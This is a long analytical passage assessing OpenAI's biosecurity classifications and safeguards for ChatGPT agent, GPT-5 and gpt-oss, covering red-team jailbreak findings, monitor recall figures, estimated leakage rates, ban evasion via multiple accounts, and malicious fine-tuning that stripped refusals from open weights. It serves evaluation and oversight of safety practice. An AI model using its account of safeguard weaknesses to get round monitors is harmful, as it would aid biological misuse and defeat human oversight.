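OpenAI published the averages and their intervals. The intervals for the differences come from the same calculation as in the invented example, which treats the two groups on each quiz as independent. That seems reasonable, because the people who took the abrin quiz without the agent would have taken the anthrax quiz with it, and vice versa. OpenAI could also have analyzed each person's two scores together, which might have given a more precise answer, but it did not report doing so.

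OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It chose a group size large enough to detect a d of 0.6, which it called a large effect, though the usual convention is that 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Based on the published intervals, a d of 0.6 would be a gain of roughly 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz.

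OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. It concluded that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting. The test is a strange choice for that purpose because it assumes the effect is no greater than 0.6 unless the data show otherwise. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, the test would have given a significant result only about 5% of the time, and it would have had a good chance of doing so only if the effect were about 1.1 or larger. OpenAI should therefore have expected a non-significant result across a wide range of worrying effects.

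The p-values still support its conclusion. If the true effect on the abrin quiz had been 0.6, about 95% of such studies would have found a larger gain than this one did. For anthrax, the figure is 99%. These results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as 0.6, though the abrin result is only just outside the range one would expect from such an effect.

A moderate effect remains possible. The abrin results are compatible with a gain of up to 15 points, a one-third improvement on a starting score of about 45%, and the anthrax results with a gain of up to 11 points. If the agent had raised scores by 7 or 8 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.3, a standard test on groups of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. OpenAI's definition of High requires "meaningful" help, and OpenAI never said that only a large effect on a quiz would count as meaningful.

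The study may also have understated the agent's usefulness, because participants had only an hour, whereas OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months of use. It also tested written answers rather than laboratory work, where a model might help more by diagnosing failures or less because it can't supply practical skill. One strength of the study was that its comparison group had search engines but no language model, which put them close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

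The study's most serious limitation for judging the threshold is that participants used a pre-release version of the product, not the helpful-only model. A flat score could mean that the agent lacked useful information or that it refused to provide it, and the study can't distinguish between the two. High capability concerns what the model could do before OpenAI adds safeguards, so OpenAI grouped the study with its tests of the safeguards and didn't use it to decide whether the model had High capability.

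OpenAI first described the study cautiously, as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance". Later in the same card, it made the stronger claim that the study had demonstrated a low risk of users piecing together dangerous information bit by bit, because novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". Two one-hour quizzes are weak evidence about what someone could collect over many sessions. Giving the same quizzes to novices with a helpful-only model would have tested the threshold better, and laboratory trials, which came later, would be better still.

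### Why OpenAI acted in July

OpenAI seems to have based its decision more on the trend than on the results. The agent scored higher than its predecessors on only one of OpenAI's four question tests, and SecureBio's staff thought it was much like o3 except where searching helped. The seven experts doubted that inexperienced users could succeed without laboratory skills. OpenAI probably would not have chosen High if it had first required a result that clearly separated the agent from o3.

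But the trend doesn't explain the timing of the decision. In April, OpenAI could have argued that o3's gain over deep research might have put it over the threshold, but it determined that o3 was below High. It still held that view in August, when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that o3 was below High and that the company had treated the agent as High.

One possible explanation is that the agent was substantially better at research in ways that OpenAI's question tests barely detected. SecureBio's findings support this, and OpenAI may have given them more weight than its short account of the decision suggests. Another is that OpenAI was more prepared to act because it had already tried out safeguards on o3, though it did not give this as a reason. Neither explanation requires the threshold to lie in the narrow gap between o3 and the agent, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

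The most visible change was in how OpenAI handled uncertainty. In April it treated models that might be near the threshold as below it, but in July it treated a somewhat better model, with the same kind of uncertainty, as above it. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) describes this as an industry-wide shift from claiming that models lacked dangerous biological capability to saying that they might have it and relying on safeguards. He argued that the companies had never shown that the previous generation of models, including OpenAI's o3-pro, was below the threshold.

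That criticism is strongest against the April decision. If a company accepts that it should act when it can't rule out a dangerous capability, the agent's results justify action, because they were far too high to be reassuring. Ho and Berg had reached a similar conclusion in June about Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They thought existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified because the possibility was plausible and hard to rule out.

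Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the classification more firmly than the system card did. He acknowledged that OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but said that releasing it without comprehensive mitigations "would have been deeply irresponsible". He also rejected the view that models only provide what people could find by searching, saying that this might have been true in 2024 but "is definitely not true today" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*).

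Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He said that without mitigations the agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's. The seven experts' assessment supports him on knowledge, but much less on laboratory skills, which they thought an inexperienced user would still lack.

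People outside OpenAI did not always distinguish between treating a model as High and finding it to be High. Nolan quoted both Barak and Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, on the lack of certainty, but also wrote that the classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Teran, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, did make the distinction in *Risky Business*. She praised OpenAI for choosing High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called such precaution essential for emerging technologies.

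OpenAI's caution is easier to defend than its explanation, because it did not say how likely it thought it was that the agent had crossed the High threshold, or what scores would have led it to classify the agent below High. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much weaker a model would have had to be to be classified below High.

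## ChatGPT agent: the safeguards the classification required

OpenAI's extra protections for o3 had been voluntary. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from Stein-Perlman's project, points out that OpenAI's case for release depended on such protections for the first time once it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

The classification also required OpenAI to write a Safeguards Report, and SAG concluded from it that the protections were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card but withheld details that could help attackers.

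### The attackers OpenAI planned for

OpenAI began by developing a threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology. A threat model describes who might misuse the agent, how, and where its help would matter. In one pathway, which defines the High threshold, novices acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In another, which the specialists identified, the agent directly helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats.

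The framework did not require OpenAI to address the risk of helping experts with known threats, because that risk falls between the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI had considered the risk limited in April, but addressed it before the launch in July. This was sensible, since the seven outside experts had expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most.

OpenAI and its advisers then divided an attack into steps, using a known respiratory virus as their example. They called a step critical if failing at it would stop or seriously delay an attacker, several types of attacker would have to take it, and AI could be central to completing it. They concentrated the safeguards on these steps.

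OpenAI concluded from this work that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give the company many chances to notice. Its main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer many questions it should refuse. OpenAI focused on these because an attacker could use one for the whole project, while a jailbreak that worked on only a single question would be of little help. It acknowledged that the analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort.

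### How the layers fit together

OpenAI sorted biological content into three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully advance practical work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to develop a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work.

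As the first layer of protection, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A vaccine researcher with an ordinary account should therefore get the same general answer as anyone else.

A fast topical classifier then checks all of the agent's traffic for content about biology. If it finds any, a slower reasoning monitor determines which category the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, so the monitor can still block a response if the model's training fails to stop the request.

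OpenAI looks for dangerous users as well as dangerous answers. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, scan conversations, and OpenAI bans people who try to use the agent to make a weapon. OpenAI said it had measures to stop them from returning under new accounts, and that it might inform the police in extreme cases.

After release, a rapid remediation team collects reports of jailbreaks from social media, the agent's traffic and a bug bounty, then confirms and patches the jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. Only people OpenAI selected could take part, testing began 12 days after release, and participants had to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI (2026) later made the bounty a permanent private programme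 for newer models and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

The last layer, a trusted access programme, was still a plan in July. OpenAI would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a version that answers dual-use questions in detail but still blocks weaponization. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a later programme of this kind for GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life-science research.

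The classification also covered chemistry, and OpenAI had promised in its framework to safeguard against both biological and chemical threats. But the categories and topical classifier it described in July deal only with biology. Apart from including chemistry in the bounty, OpenAI said little about how it would catch someone seeking a chemical weapon.

### What the safeguard tests measured

OpenAI published these results for the training and the two automated checks:

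| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Safe response to 87.9% (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| Model training | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | Safe response to 96.9% (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Topical classifier | Conversations representative of real traffic | Recall 0.960; precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | Recall 0.838; precision 0.647 |

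Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant. Flagging more content usually raises recall and lowers precision, and OpenAI chose to favour recall.

The monitor's recall was 83.8%, well below the 98.7% that OpenAI had reported for its monitor in April, but the new test was harder. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology.

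By a rough estimate, about 24 unsafe answers would get past all the layers and reach the user for every 1,000 prompts as hard as the red-teamers'. The model would answer 121 of the prompts unsafely, the classifier would send about 116 of those answers to the monitor, and the monitor would block about 97.

This count assumes that the layers fail independently and that the published rates apply to the same material. The true number could be higher, because an attack that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, or lower, because OpenAI deliberately tested the monitor on difficult cases.

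At a success rate of 24 in 1,000, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and nearly all the other attempts would end in a refusal or a block, which OpenAI could use to identify the account. OpenAI's case therefore depends heavily on catching people who keep trying and on preventing a universal jailbreak that would let them succeed every time.

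### What false alarms cost biologists

The classifier's mistakes have little effect on users. For every 10,000 conversations about biology, it would send 9,600 to the monitor, along with about 3,400 on other subjects. Those 3,400 would be checked again unnecessarily, but users would notice only if the monitor also made a mistake.

The monitor sometimes blocks answers that users should have received. If it blocked 1,000 responses like those in its test, about 647 would be dangerous and 353 would be acceptable under OpenAI's own rules. A biologist whose work comes close to the limit of what those rules allow could therefore find that about one in three blocks was a mistake.

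The share of blocks that are mistakes could be much higher in everyday use, because precision falls when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous and that the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would catch about 84 dangerous conversations and block 999 legitimate ones, so about 92% of its blocks would be mistakes. OpenAI did not publish how often the monitor blocks harmless conversations in ordinary use.

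These figures also leave out work that OpenAI blocks on purpose. If a vaccine researcher asks for detailed help that falls into the high-risk category, a refusal counts as a success. Trusted access might solve this problem for researchers OpenAI approves, but it was not available when the agent launched.

### What outside testers found

OpenAI had 16 red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety test the agent with early versions of its safeguards. They made 110 submissions that they believed showed unsafe behaviour and flagged 69 others for review, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI said that before release it had either fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it did not say how many cases had each outcome.

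FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let it get past some of the defences but not all. It warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure. Still, it thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

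The UK AI Security Institute got further, finding seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. It tested in four rounds, starting with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI said it had patched all seven attacks and would give the institute the updated system to test. When the agent came out, the public had OpenAI's word that the fixes worked but no results from an independent retest.

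OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's work on the agent and GPT-5 had by then produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, the institute believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many warnings while developing one. The institute's own *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access but does not assess the safeguards.

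The institute's testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including details of the safeguards and access to the monitor's reasoning, so their success overstates how easy an attack would be for an outsider. The number of warnings makes it reasonable to infer that an attacker would eventually lose access, but the exercise did not test this because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

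OpenAI tested bans separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. That is a good result, though OpenAI did not say whether any of them had tried to avoid detection by using several accounts. In its framework, OpenAI suggests measuring how many accounts red-teamers can create without being noticed, but it published no such figure for the agent.

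### Whether the risk was "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might lose their accounts, and it expected to find and fix any that became public. The last reason is the weakest, since anyone planning an attack would keep a working jailbreak secret, and OpenAI would then have to notice it in the agent's traffic.

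It named four other risks that remained:

- **Unclear boundaries.** Experts disagree about which dual-use information is dangerous, so some harmful content might get through. OpenAI thought its cautious policy was more likely to block too much.
- **Gradual collection.** Users might piece together dangerous information from many harmless-looking answers. OpenAI thought this unlikely.
- **Visible working.** Forbidden content might appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning or actions before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI doubted that it would be detailed enough to cause harm.
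- **Trusted access.** Once the planned programme began, safety would depend partly on the approved customers and their own security. OpenAI said its vetting would keep this risk minimal.

The only test OpenAI cited for any of these judgements was the novice quiz study, which it used to dismiss gradual collection. Its framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold it should meet. For the agent, OpenAI published only one of these thresholds, a recall of at least 0.95 for the topical classifier. It did not publish the score it required from the reasoning monitor, so readers cannot tell whether the monitor's 0.838 met it comfortably.

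AI Lab Watch concluded from the published results that the safeguards were "moderately robust". It thought OpenAI's weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system, and it doubted that bans would work, since people could open several accounts. It also argued that the red-teaming did not show how hard an attack would be, because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses testers found and nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to find more. The September update partly addresses that point, but only through OpenAI's account of the institute's views.

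AI Lab Watch still rated OpenAI's work on the agent as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's. It also worried less about misuse through a company's own service than about stolen models or models that act against their developers' intentions.

Teran was more favourable in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. She praised the cautious classification, the detailed system card, the outside testing and the plans for continued monitoring, and recommended the approach to other developers. But she thought the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access without holding back legitimate work, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker.

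Her question about speed is particularly hard to answer because OpenAI did not report how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak of the agent's biological protections, though it lists patching time as a possible measure of its safeguards. The closest evidence concerns two flaws of a different kind, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found after release and which could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That is fast, but CAISI had reported the flaws directly, whereas OpenAI would have to detect a secret jailbreak itself.

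### Whether OpenAI met its own security standard

The monitor and the account checks would not stop someone who ran a stolen copy of the model, so the framework also requires strong security for models classified as High.

In a short section of the system card on security, OpenAI said that it protects the weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring, and that dedicated teams handle intrusions, threat intelligence and insider risks. It had described the same measures in almost the same words on 18 June, when it still considered its models below High, so readers cannot tell what, if anything, it changed because of the new classification. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentioned "additional security controls" against the theft of a helpful-only version but did not say what they were.

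AI Lab Watch called the passage on security "vacuous". It noted that OpenAI claimed to have activated the safeguards associated with High capability, but did not say explicitly whether these included the required security controls. It thought OpenAI probably believed it met the standard, but that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

Outsiders can't check most of the High security standard, but they could check some of it. OpenAI requires independent auditors to validate the security of High models regularly, and says it will publish summaries of the findings and key metrics. In the agent's system card, it neither cited such an audit nor explicitly claimed to meet the standard. This doesn't show that the controls were missing. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret, but it could have named an auditor and the standard the auditor had checked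 without helping a thief much.

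## GPT-5, gpt-oss and OpenAI's later models

OpenAI had to judge twice more in August 2025 whether a model had reached High in biology. On 5 August, 19 days after launching ChatGPT agent, it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and said that the larger one had not reached High. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and treated its main reasoning model as High. Outside testers found both models close to o3, which OpenAI still considered below the threshold.

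### GPT-5: High as a way of being ready

GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which succeeded o3. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry and repeated, almost word for word, its July caveat that it lacked definitive evidence of that capability. It gave the same classification to gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking run with extra computing power in parallel.

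OpenAI apparently did not treat the fast model as High. It later named its fast chat models "Instant", and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI was treating as High.

OpenAI's reasoning had also changed since July, when it argued that small gains might together have carried ChatGPT agent over the threshold. In August it wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Taken literally, "on the cusp" means just short of the threshold, so OpenAI was claiming less about this model than about the agent while applying the same safeguards. This was practical, because OpenAI expected updates to make the model more capable and would have needed the safeguards then anyway. But it means that outsiders can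 no longer infer much from the High label about what OpenAI had found in a particular model.

The test results gave OpenAI little reason to rank gpt-5-thinking above o3. OpenAI reused the four biology tests it had given the agent, with a harder version of the virology questions, and added a fifth called TroubleshootingBench. For this test, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that could not be found online, then described realistic mistakes for the model to diagnose. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. It gave no such threshold for the other four tests.

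On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on ProtocolQA, where every model remained below the median expert, and o3 still had the best score on tacit knowledge.

SecureBio's results, averaged over ten runs, were similar:

| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
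| Human pathogens | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-Class Biology | None reported | 44.1% | 47.6% |

The differences between GPT-5 and o3 are small compared with their lead over the experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions of the two models on longer tasks. GPT-5 was slightly weaker than o3 on two tasks, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on another. SecureBio's manual testing also found the two broadly similar. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in the longer tasks.

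A helpful-only model's score could understate what an attacker would get by bypassing the ordinary model's safeguards, because removing refusals may also have removed some ability. On the human pathogens test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, about 11 points below the ordinary version, and the gap was similar for o3. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions came from different dates.

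### Why gpt-oss was a harder case

The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning OpenAI published their weights and anyone can run them on their own computers. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain such a model to stop it from refusing harmful requests, or to make it better at causing harm. OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access.

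Most of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent work only while OpenAI runs the model itself, and releasing a model's weights would break the framework's security requirement for High models. A High classification would therefore probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, whereas for GPT-5 it meant keeping existing safeguards on.

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, in the form it planned to release. The model's scores did not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds in any tracked field. OpenAI then tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

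### How OpenAI made the model more dangerous for the test

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

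The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests. They then trained it to search the web and answer biology questions. In early experiments, it had trailed human experts most at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so they also had o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained the model to spot them.

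The original safety training offers little protection once someone has the weights. The released model scored about zero on the long written questions because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the experts' score, which Wallace and colleagues put at roughly 20%.

| Test | Human scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | Experts about 20% | Above 20% |
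| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | Above 40% |
| ProtocolQA | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Above 63% but below 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Below 36.4% |

In the model card, OpenAI reported that o3 scored highest on every test in the table except the long written questions, for which OpenAI named no winner. Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version and found that it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests.

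The gap between the models was smaller in SecureBio's results. Wallace and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's four question tests. In a model card summary that also covers longer tasks and manual testing, OpenAI wrote that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for easy ways to improve the model's performance. Asking it a question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. They couldn't rule out that better data, better tools or more initial training would help. They also noted that most of their tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

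OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge by filtering hazardous biology out of its training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. This had no visible effect, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same cut in biology data. The result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to make open models safe by removing knowledge, but Wallace and colleagues suggest it may also mean that an attacker would gain little by putting the material back.

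SAG reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability", even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. OpenAI said the model did well on written questions but did not meet the indicative thresholds for debugging complex procedures. It added that the model can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI separately assessed whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models as a group significantly more dangerous. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers, and concluded that the release would not. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing and narrowed the gap between gpt-oss and other open models.

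On most tests, at least one of these models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues accepted that releasing gpt-oss might give people slightly more biological capability than existing open models did. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

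This is useful evidence about whether the release would do much harm, but it is irrelevant to whether the model was High, because OpenAI measures High against the tools available in 2021, not against rival models.

Wallace and colleagues warned that if each developer checks only that its model is no more than slightly better than the last open one, a series of small steps could reach High or even Critical. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk too. OpenAI had used nearly the same argument in July as its reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High. In August, OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, while its researchers raised the argument as a warning about future releases.

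### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI said it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty procedures and introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test that models could not have seen online.

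One urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's thresholds because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, saying that removing ProtocolQA would leave a major gap and that it was a required part of the assessment.

To METR (2025), a model's score on ProtocolQA seemed especially likely to decide whether OpenAI classified the model as High, because by METR's count o3 had beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests. That count depends on which baseline is used, since o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but not the experts' consensus. METR asked OpenAI to say which baselines a model would have to exceed, and why.

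OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had recorded before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

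METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and had only partly addressed the request for clear criteria. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a comparison of how thresholds were discussed in the draft and published versions of the fine-tuning paper. METR said it had not changed its conclusions.

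### Whether "not High" required as much evidence as "High"

A single standard of evidence does not easily explain both August decisions. To treat gpt-5-thinking as High, OpenAI needed only a plausible chance that the model, or an update to it, would cross the threshold. By that standard, OpenAI should have to show that the chance is remote before calling a model "not High".

The gpt-oss results did not show this. The fine-tuned model beat most experts on tacit knowledge but fell short on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. However, ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking had also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treated both as High, so a low score on that test was evidently not enough to rule out High capability.

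OpenAI's other main argument was that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which SAG had placed below High in April. The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker is reasonably good, and using o3 as a benchmark is consistent with treating the stronger ChatGPT agent as High. It is less consistent with treating GPT-5 as High, because SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking about equal to o3. The argument also depends on the April decision being right, and OpenAI made that decision before it adopted the more cautious approach. If OpenAI had classified o3 in August by the reasoning it applied to GPT-5, it would probably have treated o3 as High, and a comparison with o3 would then have been much less reassuring.

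OpenAI did demand more of gpt-oss in one respect. It put considerable effort into training the model to be dangerous, to try to find the upper bound of its capability rather than just a lower bound. This partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's framework lacks a safety margin. OpenAI published no comparable effort to train ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking for biological harm, beyond making them helpful-only. Its estimate of gpt-oss's capability was therefore probably better than its estimates for the models it treated as High, but it had not published what level of capability would have been too high for gpt-oss.

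The difference in outcome is easier to understand by comparing the burden of precautions with their expected benefit. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm that precautions would prevent if it has, and C is the burden of those precautions. The precautions are worthwhile when p × H > C, that is, when p > C/H.

For a model that OpenAI runs itself, C is fairly low, since the main drawbacks are having to run the monitors and wrongly blocking some biologists. If C were 1 and H were 20, in invented units, a 5% chance would be enough to justify the safeguards. For an open model, the only dependable precaution is not to release it. If C were 10 for that precaution and H were still 20, the probability would have to exceed 50%. Similar open models reduce H, because an attacker could use one of those instead, but H is also higher because nobody can recall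 published weights.

So OpenAI could reasonably have released gpt-oss while being about as unsure of its capability as it was of GPT-5's. That would justify the release, but it wouldn't make the model any less capable. OpenAI included "available safeguards" in its answer to METR, which suggests that it may have confused two questions that its framework separates: what a model can do and what protection it needs. Wallace and colleagues use almost the same words, but they are describing the overall risk of the release, which does depend on safeguards. OpenAI would have been more transparent if it had said that it couldn't rule out High capability in gpt-oss but expected the release to add little risk, though its framework offers no obvious way to release an open model on that basis.

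### From "no definitive evidence" to "met our threshold"

OpenAI kept the classification for GPT-5's successors, and its wording gradually changed:

| Model | Date | What OpenAI said about High in biology |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | "Did not reach" High, even after fine-tuning |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7 August 2025 | Treated as High without "definitive evidence"; "on the cusp" |
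| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | First Instant model treated as High |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 3 June 2026 | Evaluations "met our threshold for High capability"; launch treated as High |

OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) that its safety measures for those models were largely the same as for GPT-5.

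Test scores were higher by April 2026, when SecureBio evaluated early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. These versions were among the best models on SecureBio's question tests and beat all the expert scores. They also did well on longer tasks, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a specialist life-science model, on 16 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and released a new version built on GPT-5.5 in June. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made its strongest statement about High, writing that the new version's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the threshold for Critical. It no longer said that it lacked definitive evidence, a caveat it had repeated for GPT-5 ten months earlier.

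This sentence is the closest OpenAI came to confirming High capability, but it could mean either that OpenAI had found that the model meaningfully helps novices or only that the model's scores had reached the indicative thresholds. Later in the same card, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating this launch as High capability", as it had for GPT-5.5, and that it based this conclusion on the evaluations it described.

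Those evaluations support the more modest reading. Four of the six tested troubleshooting and biological knowledge, and OpenAI had developed them from its earlier tests. The other two were new tests of biological design. None measured what novices could do with the model's help. The results were the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had in 2025, though they may well have been much stronger.

The finding also doesn't settle the status of earlier models. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained on extra biology data, matched or beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on five of the six tests, so OpenAI could have been surer about the specialist model than about the general one. In a post about its biodefence programme, OpenAI still described ChatGPT agent as the first model it had "treated as" High, and did not say that later evidence had proved the classification right.

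### How OpenAI judges the Critical level in biology

The two new design tests are more relevant to Critical, because they relate to creating new threats. In one, the model receives five similar proteins and has to identify which bind to a target. Only one does, but the model isn't told this. Existing design software rates all five as promising, so the model can succeed only by using information that the software doesn't capture.

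OpenAI proposed treating this ability as a concern for biological risk once a model answers 50% of questions correctly. It reasoned that errors compound over the many steps of a biological project, so a model would have to be reliable at each step to make a large difference. By this reasoning, 50% is a cautious threshold. If a project had five independent steps, a model with a 50% success rate at each would have about a 3% chance of completing all five, compared with 59% for a model with a 90% success rate.

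In the other test, the model designs DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins and competes with a free design program. OpenAI set the threshold for significant ability at winning 80% of the time, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 performed significantly below it. The thresholds for these two tests are more informative than most of OpenAI's biology thresholds, because readers can see the required score and, at least for the protein test, the reason for it. The tests still cover only a narrow part of what an expert would need to create a new threat.

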